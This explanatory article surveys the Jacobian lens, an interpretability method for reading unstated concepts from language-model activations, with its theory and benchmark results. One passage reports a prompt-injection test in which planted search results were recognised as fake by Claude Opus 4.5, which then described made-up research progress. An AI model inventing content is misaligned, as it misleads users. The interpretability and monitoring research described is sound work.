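Fitting a lens to a model whose residual stream holds 1,024 numbers takes 1,024 backward passes per text, or about a million for the full recipe of 1,000 texts, although a GPU can run several at a time. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's study of how much computation the method needs, fitted a lens to GPT-2 medium, which has a residual stream of this size. On one L4 GPU, 100 texts took 40 minutes, and the study estimated that all 1,000 would take about 6.7 hours.

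Fewer texts are often enough. According to the reference code, about 100 are usable, and on Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10. On GPT-2 medium, the error in the matrix fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of texts. The error was about four times larger at layer 4 than at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many texts to reach the same accuracy.

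Reading with the Jacobian lens takes one more matrix product than the logit lens, which adds about 2% to the compute for a reading on GPT-2 medium. Most of the compute goes to scoring the whole vocabulary. Scoring it at one layer takes 17% as much compute as running the model on that token, and scoring it at all 24 layers takes about four times as much as running the model. A monitor that checks only 1,000 chosen words at five layers adds less than 2% to the compute for running the model.

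The engineer warns against applying softmax to such a short list. If every word on the list is about violence, softmax still divides 100% among them, so one may appear prominent even when the user asked about the weather. The raw scores avoid this problem.

### J-lens vectors and the J-space

Checking a single word takes little computation because its score is the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector. These fixed vectors, called J-lens vectors, are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, with one for each vocabulary token. In the toy model, the vector for "sun" is (0, 1) and the vector for "moon" is (1, 0). *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the details for real models, where a normalisation step first multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant and then divides everything by the vector's size. The constants can be included in the J-lens vectors,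 and the division scales every word's score by the same factor, so the dot products alone determine the ranking.

A model has many more tokens than an activation has numbers, so we can write almost any activation as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors, in many different ways. We therefore learn nothing about an activation from knowing that such a sum exists. Gurnee and colleagues make the sum informative by limiting the number of vectors, usually to 25 or fewer, and forbidding negative coefficients. The activations that can be written this way form the J-space.

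The J-space is a collection of cones, one for each permitted set of vectors. It isn't a vector space, because the sum of two of its members can require more vectors than are allowed. Most activations lie outside the J-space, so the researchers look for the nearest point inside it, which they call the activation's J-space component, and treat the difference as the remainder. If the toy model allows only one vector, the J-space consists of two rays. The nearest point to (3, 1) is then (3, 0), which is three units of "moon", and the remainder is (0, 1).

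Finding the nearest point exactly would mean trying every possible set of vectors, so an algorithm called gradient pursuit approximates it. The algorithm selects the J-lens vector that best matches the activation, adjusts the weights of all the vectors selected so far to reduce the error, subtracts their weighted sum from the activation, and repeats these steps on what is left. The name refers to the gradient of the reconstruction error, and the algorithm doesn't backpropagate through the language model.

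The words that gradient pursuit selects can differ from those at the top of the ranked list. Suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0) for "spider", (0.96, −0.28) for "spiders" and (0, 1) for "legs", and the activation is again (3, 1). The dot products are 3, 2.6 and 1, so "spiders" ranks second. Gradient pursuit first subtracts three times the "spider" vector, which leaves (0, 1). The dot products with this remainder are −0.28 for "spiders" and 1 for "legs", so it selects "legs" second. Selecting words this way removes much of the repetition from plurals, synonyms and translations.

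To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the median was about 25. With that many vectors, the J-space component explained at most about 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, points out that this doesn't mean the J-space occupies 10% of the model's dimensions, and that variance doesn't convert directly into an amount of information.

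Even vectors that stand for a nameable concept lie mostly outside the J-space. The researchers built such vectors by recording activations after the request "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. The J-space component, built from up to 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of their variance. A J-lens vector is therefore a small part of how the model represents a concept. It might still be an important part, but only experiments that edit the activation can show that. Some of what lies outside the J-space is bookkeeping. For example, when the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into learned features, the features least aligned with the J-space included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

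### What the readouts contain

The J-lens can return words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the readout showed "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". When the model received a fluorescent protein's amino-acid sequence as a string of letters, the J-lens returned words for what the protein does. On the same prompt, the logit lens returned mostly noise, and the tuned lens returned the next letter of the sequence. The reference code's demonstration uses a face drawn in keyboard characters, and the lens returns "nose" at the "^".

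Another case involved a prompt injection, text planted in a model's input to manipulate it. When Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web for interpretability research, a testing program returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. As the model processed those results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". The model's reply ignored the results and described made-up research progress.

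Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model had recognised the injection. The words "injection" and "poison" support this, as does their position inside the planted text. But the list doesn't show what "fake" refers to, and the model was about to write something fake itself. The researchers acknowledge the general problem that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. They also found some readouts in the middle layers that they couldn't interpret.

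A word in the readout may not stand for a separate thought either. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of animals that began with "shark", the readout after that one word included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of 80 related words, nearly every word, including those still to come, appeared in the top 25 at some middle layer after the model had read only a few items. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at the same time. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared almost immediately. The simplest explanation is that the model represented the category and the lens displayed it as many of its members. Finding "whale" in such a readout therefore doesn't show that the model had whales in particular in mind.

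The readout can also omit information that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with line breaks at roughly the right width, which requires some record of line length, yet the readout contained no numbers while it did so. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage. Similarly, "past" appeared when the model was asked when the events took place, but not when it only had to predict the next word, although it chose the right tense in both cases. A missing word may therefore mean only that the task didn't require the model to report that information.

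### How the readout changes with depth

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of each model from 0 to 100 and describe three ranges in Sonnet 4.5. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contain recognisable concepts, and after that they mainly show the next token. In the copying task, for example, the arithmetic disappeared from the readouts in the last few layers and "edly", the rest of "crookedly", appeared instead.

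Several measurements change at about the same depths. Around layer 38, the scores begin to concentrate on a few words, and the top-scoring word starts to stay the same from one token to the next. Near the final layer, the top word changes more often between tokens and increasingly matches the model's prediction. These changes are more gradual in some models.

*J-Space* gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the J-lens readout, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word at layers 22 to 24, followed by body parts such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. With the logit lens, the lower layers gave continuations like "been" and "not", and "spider" didn't appear until after layer 26. "Eight" followed at layer 29. This is only one prompt, but in it the J-lens showed the unstated step, the spider, several layers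 earlier than the logit lens did.

The noise in the early layers could mean that the model hasn't yet formed concepts it could put into words, or that it has, but the lens can't read them. All the measurements above come from the lens, so they can't tell us which is true. The lens may be the problem, because early J-lens vectors lie close to a small subspace, which makes words harder to tell apart, and the GPT-2 study found that the early matrices are the hardest to estimate.

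One experiment found a change at the same depth without using the lens. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and filled in the country with a blend of two countries' input vectors. As they shifted the blend from one country to the other, the activation in early layers changed smoothly. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the first country's activation and then jumped to the second's. This suggests that the change at this depth isn't an artifact of the lens, but it doesn't show that earlier layers contain nothing readable.

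### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't return "photosynthesis" if the model's vocabulary splits that word. On a prompt with photosynthesis as its hidden step, the closest it returned was "phot". In a test scenario about blackmail, it returned "black", which a reader could easily misunderstand. Averaging the vectors of a phrase's tokens is a poor solution because, as Gong and colleagues point out, "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. Differentiating the probability of the whole phrase is also awkward, since the model has to produce the first token before it can assign a probability to the second.

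Gurnee and colleagues offer two extensions. For the first, the template lens, they chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each stop just before one of them. They averaged the activations at the end of the passages for a word $w$ to get $\mu_w$, then computed the word's vector as

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. The formula contains no derivatives, but a result called Stein's lemma connects it to the J-lens. If activations followed a normal distribution, the average gradient of the probability of saying $w$ would point in roughly this direction. Real activations don't follow one, so the resemblance is only approximate.

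On 126 prompts with hidden steps of one to four tokens, the J-lens got much worse as the hidden step grew longer, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. However, the template lens's early-layer readouts sometimes skip to the final answer, like the tuned lens's. The template lens also ranks some words highly on many texts for no apparent reason, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

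The second extension, the oracle lens, removes that last restriction by training two additional models. One learns to turn any phrase into a template-style vector. The other, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes phrases whose vectors together reconstruct the activation. On a piece of faulty code, the oracle lens produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug much more precisely than a list of single words could. Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling to even out the directions. Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing it for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 GPU.

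Their own method, Concept Lens, needs much less preparation. It works in two stages:

1. To propose candidates, it takes words from the J-lens ranking as possible first tokens, and has the model complete each into a phrase with the original prompt in view.
2. To score a candidate, it inserts the phrase into a fixed text that asks the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The activations over the sentence about Paris, minus their usual values, supply a vector for the phrase. The method converts this vector to the layer under study and measures how closely its direction matches the original activation, with both translated by the J-lens.

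One test prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model must get from "black hole" to "event horizon". In Llama 3.1 8B, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first. Across five models and 2,400 prompts, Concept Lens put the hidden phrase in its top ten at some middle layer 36.6% of the time. With the R-lens, a J-lens fitted with altered backward-pass rules, the figure was 54.5%. For the template lens, it was 21.7%, even with an enlarged list of 38,400 concepts.

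Most failures came from the first stage. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model and the underlying lens. The template lens also rose to 68–81%, so much of its disadvantage came from its list containing only about a quarter of the phrases.

Evidence about the activation has to come from the scores rather than the proposed phrases, because the model sees the prompt when it proposes a phrase and could find the right one by solving the puzzle again. Given the prompt and the correct first token, it completed the right phrase 89.9% of the time. Gong and colleagues checked the scores by keeping the candidates fixed and substituting the activation from a matched prompt with a different hidden phrase. The ranking shifted towards the new phrase.

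They also tested the phrase vectors on cases with a known answer, by forcing the model to read 500 single-token words as two pieces each, such as "airport" as "air" and "port". The vector from the second stage was closest to the word's own J-lens vector 98.0–99.8% of the time, compared with at most 66.8% for vectors built from the pieces. This is good evidence that the second stage can reassemble a word, but the test covers only words that already have their own token, unlike "black hole".

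## Mathematical analyses of what an averaged Jacobian picks out

A Jacobian describes a network accurately only near the activation where it is computed. The J-lens averages Jacobians from many thousands of activations, and calculus does not guarantee that this average describes the network accurately near any activation.

Suppose one context's Jacobian multiplies an activation's first number by 9 and its second by 1, while another context's multiplies them by 1 and 9. Each matrix has a strong direction and a weak one, but their average multiplies both numbers by 5, so it has neither. Ostrow and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with matrices of any size. They also computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models, on texts including Swahili encyclopedia articles, recipes and database queries. In their plots, the mean differs from the individual matrices in both its directions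 and their strengths. An explanation of the lens therefore has to identify which properties of the individual Jacobians remain in their average.

### Magnitude and coherence

Their explanation starts with a small nudge to an activation along a direction $v$ of length 1. Let $K$ be the Jacobian from that activation to the final-layer vector $\tau$ tokens later, in a context $c$, which means a particular position in a particular text. The response to the nudge is then $Kv$. They measure three properties of these responses:

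- Magnitude, $a$, is the average length of the response over all contexts and lags.
- Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is the share of that length that remains after averaging over later tokens within each context. It is 1 if the nudge pushes every later output the same way, and 0 if the pushes cancel.
- Context coherence, $\rho_c$, is the share of the remaining length that survives averaging over contexts as well.

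In symbols,

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert Kv\rVert \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau Kv\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert Kv\rVert} \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau} Kv\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau Kv\rVert}$$

Each denominator cancels against the numerator before it, so the product is the length of the averaged response:

$$a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v) = \lVert Jv\rVert$$

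The direction with the largest product is the lens's leading singular direction, which the matrix stretches most. Each later singular direction has the largest product among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

The sun and moon example from the previous section has two contexts and a single lag, so lag coherence is 1 throughout.

| Direction | Response in first context | Response in second context | Average response | Magnitude | Context coherence | Product |
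|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In either context, a nudge along (1, 0) moves the output 41% further than a nudge along the second direction, but half of its effect reverses between contexts. Averaging cancels that half, so the averaged Jacobian gives the two directions equal weight.

The product formula holds for any collection of matrices, including random ones, so it can't by itself be evidence about language models. To argue that the lens finds features with a general role, Ostrow and colleagues add a simplified model of the Jacobians. It assumes that some response channels have the same input and output directions in every context, and that each channel's strength changes by a fixed factor per layer and another per token, without the effects growing with distance. It also assumes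 that the rest of the Jacobian, which varies with context, is no stronger on average than the shared part, and that its responses to the same nudge overlap little between contexts. Under these assumptions, an overlap of 1% leaves the averaged remainder at most a tenth as strong as the strongest shared channel. If the shared channels also differ enough in strength, the lens's leading directions lie close to the shared ones. Ostrow and colleagues call this model illustrative, and it is the part of the theory that most needs testing.

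### Influence without variance

None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-number example. A nudge to the first number always pushes the output the same way. A nudge to the second has an equally strong effect, but its sign flips from token to token and from context to context. The averaged Jacobian keeps the first number and discards the second. If the second number has 100 times the variance of the first across real texts, the direction that the lens keeps explains about 1% of the variance in the activations. If the variances are swapped, it explains about 99%, with the same Jacobians.

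This fits the finding of Gurnee and colleagues that the J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of activation variance. But the theory would have fitted a share of 90% equally well, so the match isn't a successful prediction. The theory does establish that a lens direction's low variance isn't evidence against its influence.

The J-lens vector for a word is a weighted sum of the singular directions, which aren't themselves words. Each direction's weight is its singular value times the dot product of its output-side vector with the word's row in the unembedding matrix. The theory doesn't cover breaking an activation down into a few J-lens vectors.

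### Tests on open models

To see whether real lenses behave this way, the researchers fitted a J-lens to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B, each time from the middle layer to the last. They measured all three factors for each lens's 50 leading directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes, none of which they had used for fitting. Each factor fell steadily with rank, and the lens directions were more coherent than random ones in every model.

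Three other methods select directions that have large variance, change slowly from token to token, or predict the activations' own future. These directions showed much less order than the J-lens directions. The comparison is biased towards the J-lens, because it selects directions for the product of the three factors, while the other methods don't take the output into account. The ranking's transfer from encyclopedia articles to poems and contracts is more informative. Surprisingly, on Qwen3 14B, the directions of greatest variance matched the lens directions in magnitude after the first five.

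Magnitude is the least reliable of the three measures because it depends on how one measures length. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that only the product of a J-lens vector with an activation is independent of the model's coordinates. If the sun and moon model stored its first number at ten times the size and later layers compensated, a nudge of length 1 along (1, 0) would have a tenth of its former effect, and (0, 1) would become the leading direction. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the two coherences, because they are ratios.

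A similar problem arises at the output. The unfinished forum post *an exploration of the j lens* reports that Gemma 4 31B shrinks some directions of its final-layer vector about 30 times more than others before it scores the vocabulary. A few directions seemed to dominate when measured by plain length, but steering along them did very little. Ostrow and colleagues used plain length in their tests on open models, so some of their high-magnitude directions may affect the models' output less than their magnitudes suggest.

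### A process with known hidden states

Nobody knows beforehand which features in a language model should be coherent. Ostrow and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on a hidden Markov model, a random process whose hidden states change over time and produce visible tokens. This one had three hidden states, each a position on its own ring. At each step, a state usually moved around its ring at a fixed speed but sometimes jumped to a random position. One token in five revealed all three positions and the rest were blank, so a good predictor had to remember the last revealed positions and use them to estimate the current ones.

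The best possible predictor for this process, called a Bayes filter, has an exact formula, which the researchers used to calculate all three factors in advance. They ran three versions of the task, each designed to vary mainly one factor. In the third version, a separate visible signal, called the key, determined whether a token showed a state correctly or reversed.

| What differed between the hidden states | Values | Predicted factor |
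|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing without a random jump | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | Magnitude: 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 |
| Steps round an eight-place ring per token | 0, 2, 4 | Lag coherence: 1, 0.35, 0.24 |
| Share of reveals that show the true position | 100%, 87.5%, 50% | Context coherence: 1, 0.75, 0 |

They trained eight two-layer transformers on each version, then checked which hidden state each leading lens direction represented. In the magnitude version, the lens ranked the states in the predicted order every time. In the lag version, it did so every time at the first layer and in all but one model at the second. The predicted order also appeared in the context version, but less cleanly, and several directions tracked other things, such as whether the current token revealed anything. The transformers also treated the half-reversed state much more consistently across contexts than the Bayes filter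 did.

A harder test was predicting when two hidden states would swap places in the ranking. The theory gives an exact value for how persistent a stationary state must be to overtake a rotating one. The Bayes filter closely matched this value, and across 220 trained transformers the swap came within about 0.07 of it. These results make the theory a credible account of the averaging. However, the transformers had two layers and were trained on an artificial process, and for them the theory predicts only the ranking, not the sizes of the factors.

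### Lenses for faster-changing information

Averaging over later tokens removes responses that change quickly, much as a long camera exposure blurs moving objects. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that a document's topic has steady effects and that a word's grammatical type does not. To recover the faster effects, they propose a family called ω-J-lenses:

$$J^{\omega} = \mathbb{E}_c\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} e^{-i\omega\tau}K(c,\tau)$$

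Here $H$ is the number of later tokens and $\omega$ sets the rate of change to look for. At $\omega = 0$ the formula is the ordinary average. At $\omega = \pi$ it reverses the sign at every other token, so a response that alternates between +1 and −1 adds up instead of canceling. In the ring task, each hidden state stood out most when $\omega$ matched its speed of rotation. That result comes from a single training run, and the idea that such a lens would isolate syntax in a full-sized model is still a suggestion.

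The researchers also use lag coherence to explain why Claude's readouts showed arithmetic while it copied an unrelated sentence. They argue that the sum stayed relevant at every token. This explanation is looser than the rest of the theory, because lag coherence describes how one nudge affects later outputs, not how long a concept stays in the activations.

### The least-squares account

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain the lens differently. Consider the function $f$ that takes an activation $h$ to the average of the current and later final-layer vectors. Of all straight-line approximations to $f$, the one with the smallest average squared error has the slope

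$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

which is ordinary linear regression. By Stein's lemma, the result that also connects the template lens to the J-lens, this slope equals the average Jacobian exactly if the activations follow a normal distribution. On this account the J-lens approximates the best linear forecast of what the model is going to output.

Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from normally distributed, with heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that activity in the J-space itself is "spiky", with long stretches near zero and occasional large values.

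A small example shows how much this can matter. Let $x$ be the strength of "France" in an activation. Later layers pass $x$ straight to the score for France, and for every unit of $x$ above 1 they add 2 to the score for Paris. In 99 texts out of 100, $x$ is 0, and in the other it is 10. The derivative for Paris is 2 in that one text and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.02. Regression instead draws a line from a Paris score of 0 to a Paris score of 18, which has a slope of 1.8. When the two methods read the activation with $x = 10$, they disagree:

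| Method | France | Paris | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average derivative | 10 | 0.2 | France |
| Regression | 10 | 18 | Paris |

If $x$ had followed a normal distribution, the two rows would have been identical.

Yan and colleagues had already derived an exact expression for the gap between the regression slope and the average Jacobian. The gap depends on how the output varies with the activations' departure from a normal distribution. They add a second error for curvature that a linear fit cannot capture. Both errors shrank towards the final layer of Qwen3 8B, which they propose as the reason early readouts are noisy. Their formula for the total error adds the two squared errors, which is exact only if the activations are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions.

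This answers the charge that they overlooked the problem, but it doesn't make the gap small in the middle layers, where the J-lens is most useful. Close to the output, even the logit lens works. In the middle layers, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer on prompts where the J-lens shows the hidden intermediate step. Two methods that approximated the same regression shouldn't differ like that. The comparison is imperfect, because the tuned lens is fitted to the next-word probabilities and not to later final-layer vectors. Still, it suggests that the departure from normality is a large part of why the J-lens is useful.

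### Short horizons and a few positions

The other half of Yan and colleagues' account doesn't depend on a normal distribution. For each pair of positions, they measured the squared size of the Jacobian from one to the other, which they call its energy. A small share of pairs held most of the energy, and this concentration increased with depth. The strong pairs formed two patterns. In one, a position was linked to itself or to one just after it, which they associate with predicting the next few words. In the other, particular positions influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones, which they associate with concepts.

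If the remaining pairs contribute mostly noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. On Qwen3 8B, a lens built from the strongest fifth of pairs ranked the hidden concept in its top ten at an average of 22.1 layer-position combinations per prompt, versus 18.7 for the ordinary lens. But the filter did not improve results on the multi-step factual questions.

The division into two functions was less well supported. When the researchers removed every position's effect on itself, the lens got worse at next-word prediction, as expected, but it also found the hidden concept less often. They concede that the two functions are less separate than their plots suggested, and describe the work as unfinished. The result also matters for the coherence theory, because Ostrow and colleagues count lags starting one token ahead, which excludes these same-position effects. The product formula would still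 hold if these effects were included, but the measured coherences might change.

### Why there should be shared directions

Both theories describe what averaging does to a network's Jacobians, but neither explains why a network would have concept directions that behave consistently enough to remain after averaging. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers an informal explanation in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*.

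When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves facts about Jordan at the word "Jordan", before the later words determine which facts are needed. "Basketball" and "Chicago" both go into the residual stream. Many later computations might use "basketball", and they should treat it the same way whichever player it came from, so it is efficient for the model to represent the concept with one direction per layer. By the same reasoning, if only one circuit writes a piece of information and only one reads it, they can use a direction that no other circuit uses, and the lens may miss it.

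It is less obvious why this direction should relate to the output word "basketball". Nanda's first reason is that some later computations simply output the word, perhaps after attention has moved it to another position. "Basketball" is unlikely to come straight after "Jordan" but quite likely to come later, so averaging over later positions should help. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, lenses limited to a single target token did only slightly better than the logit lens. Yan and colleagues found that later positions mattered less, since a lens built only from each position's effect on itself lost about 9% of its score for hidden concepts.

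His second reason is that training should gradually line up the concept's direction with the output word's. The circuits could use any direction for the concept, as long as they all use the same one. Each training step pushes that direction a little, in a partly arbitrary way. If there are 1,000 pushes of roughly equal size, each with a tenth of its length pointing towards the output word, those tenths add up to 100 times the length of one push, while the arbitrary parts mostly cancel and leave about 32.

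Nanda presents this as a best guess and says that other arrangements are conceivable. The argument gives good reason to think that shared directions would be useful and easy for training to find, but it can't establish how many of a model's concepts work this way.

Shared directions alone don't explain why the J-lens shows hidden steps where regression skips ahead. The review explained the difference by saying that a tiny nudge on an unrelated prompt doesn't set off later inferences. The France example shows that this depends heavily on the fitting texts being unrelated. The average derivative for Paris was only 0.02 because 99 of the 100 texts had nothing to do with France. If half of them had been about France, it would have been 1, the same as the derivative for France itself. So a lens fitted to a narrow collection of texts might show more inferences and fewer hidden steps.

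### What coherence does not establish

The averaged Jacobian also depends on how the model would respond to changes in its activations that never occur on real text. Activations from real text fill only a small part of the available space, but a Jacobian covers every direction. Suppose the second number in the sun and moon model were 1 on every real text. The whole score for "sun" would then come from the effect of changing that number.

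In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) separate directions in which activations vary on real text from directions in which they don't. If activations are sums of a few concept vectors, the part of the lens that follows real variation maps each concept to the average output when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. The model's behaviour on real text doesn't determine the rest of the lens, so two models with the same outputs on that text can have different readouts. Mackey and colleagues found that discarding this undetermined part made the lens substantially worse. In the middle and later layers, much of the part that follows real variation cancels out in the average. The lens's success therefore depends partly on how training happens to shape directions that real text doesn't test, and neither Stein's lemma nor the coherence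 theory explains why those directions should be informative.

A direction's coherence is fixed before the lens reads any activation, so even perfect coherence does not show that a readout is true. If a model mistakes Sydney for Australia's capital, an ideal lens will return "Sydney". Coherence also does not show that the model uses a concept on a given prompt, because it describes the effect of a small change to the activation, averaged over other texts. Later layers may ignore the concept altogether on that prompt.

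Averaging also causes the reverse error, in which the lens misses information that the model uses. In the ring task, the state that tokens reversed half the time has a context coherence of 0 for the Bayes filter, so the filter's lens gives it no weight. Yet the filter tracks that state as closely as the other two, and it matters just as much for predicting the next token. Ostrow and colleagues give a similar example from language, a prompt that declares "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process every statement differently. Fitting the lens to more text wouldn't recover such effects, because a larger sample makes the cancellation more complete. Ostrow and colleagues suggest searching deliberately for directions with low context coherence, but such a search would have to separate context-dependent information from noisy directions.

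## Tests on prompts whose intermediate step is known

The mathematical accounts of the J-lens don't predict how often its readouts are right. To measure that, researchers use many prompts like the champagne one, where they know the unstated concept in advance, and check how highly each lens ranks it.

### Six kinds of prompt

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of such prompts for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and Anthropic released them with *jacobian-lens*. Each hidden concept is a single token that does not appear in the prompt and is not the predicted output. The first three examples below come from *iLens* (2026), by Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, which reused four of the sets. The other examples are illustrations.

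| Family | Example | Hidden concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "The color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
| Multilingual | "Lo opuesto de grande es" (Spanish for "the opposite of big is") | opposite, big |
| Order of operations | (2 + 3) × 4 | 5 |
| Poetry | A line of verse that ends in "night", before the next line begins | a planned rhyme, such as "light" |
| Association | A description of a funeral | grief |
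| Typo | A sentence that ends in "langauge" | language |

A hit means something different in each family of prompts. In the multihop and arithmetic prompts, the hidden concept is a step towards the answer. In the multilingual example, "opposite" and "big" are translations of words in the prompt, so finding them suggests that the model represents Spanish text in a form close to English, not that it has inferred anything. The typo prompts test whether the model has recognised a misspelled word.

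### How the scoring works

For each prompt, the researchers choose one token position and read it at every layer. A hidden concept counts as recovered at $k$ if it is among the top $k$ words in at least one layer, and pass@k is the share of hidden concepts recovered.

To get one number per lens, Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Falling from rank 1 to rank 10 lowers the score as much as falling from 10 to 100. If the largest $k$ were 1,000, a concept whose best rank is 10 would score about two-thirds, and one whose best rank is 100 about one-third.

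Counting a hit at any layer gives a lens many attempts. A useless lens that put 100,000 words in a new random order at each of 60 layers would rank the hidden concept in the top ten at some layer only 0.6% of the time, but in the top 1,000 about 45% of the time. Hits at small values of $k$ are therefore much better evidence. The rule also gives a lens that shows "Mars" at one late layer the same credit as a lens that shows it through half the network.

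### Anthropic's comparison of three lenses

The J-lens scored highest on all six families. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association, and large on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing. At the positions read in those two families, the next token is a full stop or a line break, which is what the tuned lens is trained to return.

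The J-lens's lead over the logit lens on multihop prompts is small partly because of the scoring. On the Mars prompt, the J-lens showed "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (of 100) it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Both lenses get full credit for finding "Mars". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that hidden concepts are probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well, so these scores don't capture an advantage at earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues themselves describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

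On the same prompt, the tuned lens's top word was "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared at some layers but ranked below predictions of the output. The researchers attribute this to the tuned lens picking up early signs of what kind of word the answer will be, and from then on returning the most likely word of that kind. A reader who looked only at the top word would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model had determined the answer by layer 38.

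At still earlier layers, the tuned lens hardly uses the activation. Its fitted matrix is close to the identity up to about layer 33, and without its fitted offset, its readouts nearly match the logit lens's. The offset is the same for every prompt, so the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens at these layers comes from information about which words are likely in general. None of the three lenses gives meaningful readouts there.

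Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens predicted the model's own next-token probabilities. The tuned lens, which is trained for this task, did best at every depth. The J-lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

### Results on other models

*The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, ran all six sets on Qwen3.5 0.8B, a small open model. It fitted the lens on 100 Wikipedia texts, which took about 11 hours on a laptop. The scores are areas under the pass@k curve.

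| Family | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens scored higher than the other lens in every comparison, but both scored low on association and poetry. Those low scores are hard to interpret because a small model may not plan its rhymes, in which case there would be no planned rhyme for a lens to detect.

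The tutorial's main example has a similar problem. The prompt is French for "the season after summer is", and the J-lens ranked "season" near the top around layers 16 and 17 of 24, where the logit lens ranked it below 999th. But the model failed the task, giving "année" (year) a probability of 67% and "automne" (autumn) 2.3%. "Season" is also a translation of a word in the prompt. The readout is therefore evidence that French and English share a representation in the model, but not that the model took a step towards the right answer.

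Banayeeanzade and colleagues got more mixed results on larger models. They used the typo, multilingual, multihop and order-of-operations sets, and added a dual task, in which the model does silent arithmetic while writing an unrelated sentence. They measured pass@10 at each layer and averaged across layers, so a lens scores higher if it shows a concept at many layers. Each cell below gives the J-lens's percentage first, then the logit lens's.

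| Model | Typo | Multilingual | Multihop | Order of operations | Dual task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.7 / 16.7 | 15.2 / 23.0 | 11.5 / 7.8 | 8.8 / 13.6 | 6.8 / 8.1 | 9.4 / 13.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 14.3 / 11.1 | 25.7 / 29.2 | 18.4 / 5.5 | 27.2 / 25.2 | 10.6 / 10.6 | 19.2 / 16.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 18.3 / 13.1 | 33.7 / 20.4 | 24.5 / 11.3 | 24.0 / 30.3 | 15.4 / 6.1 | 23.2 / 16.2 |
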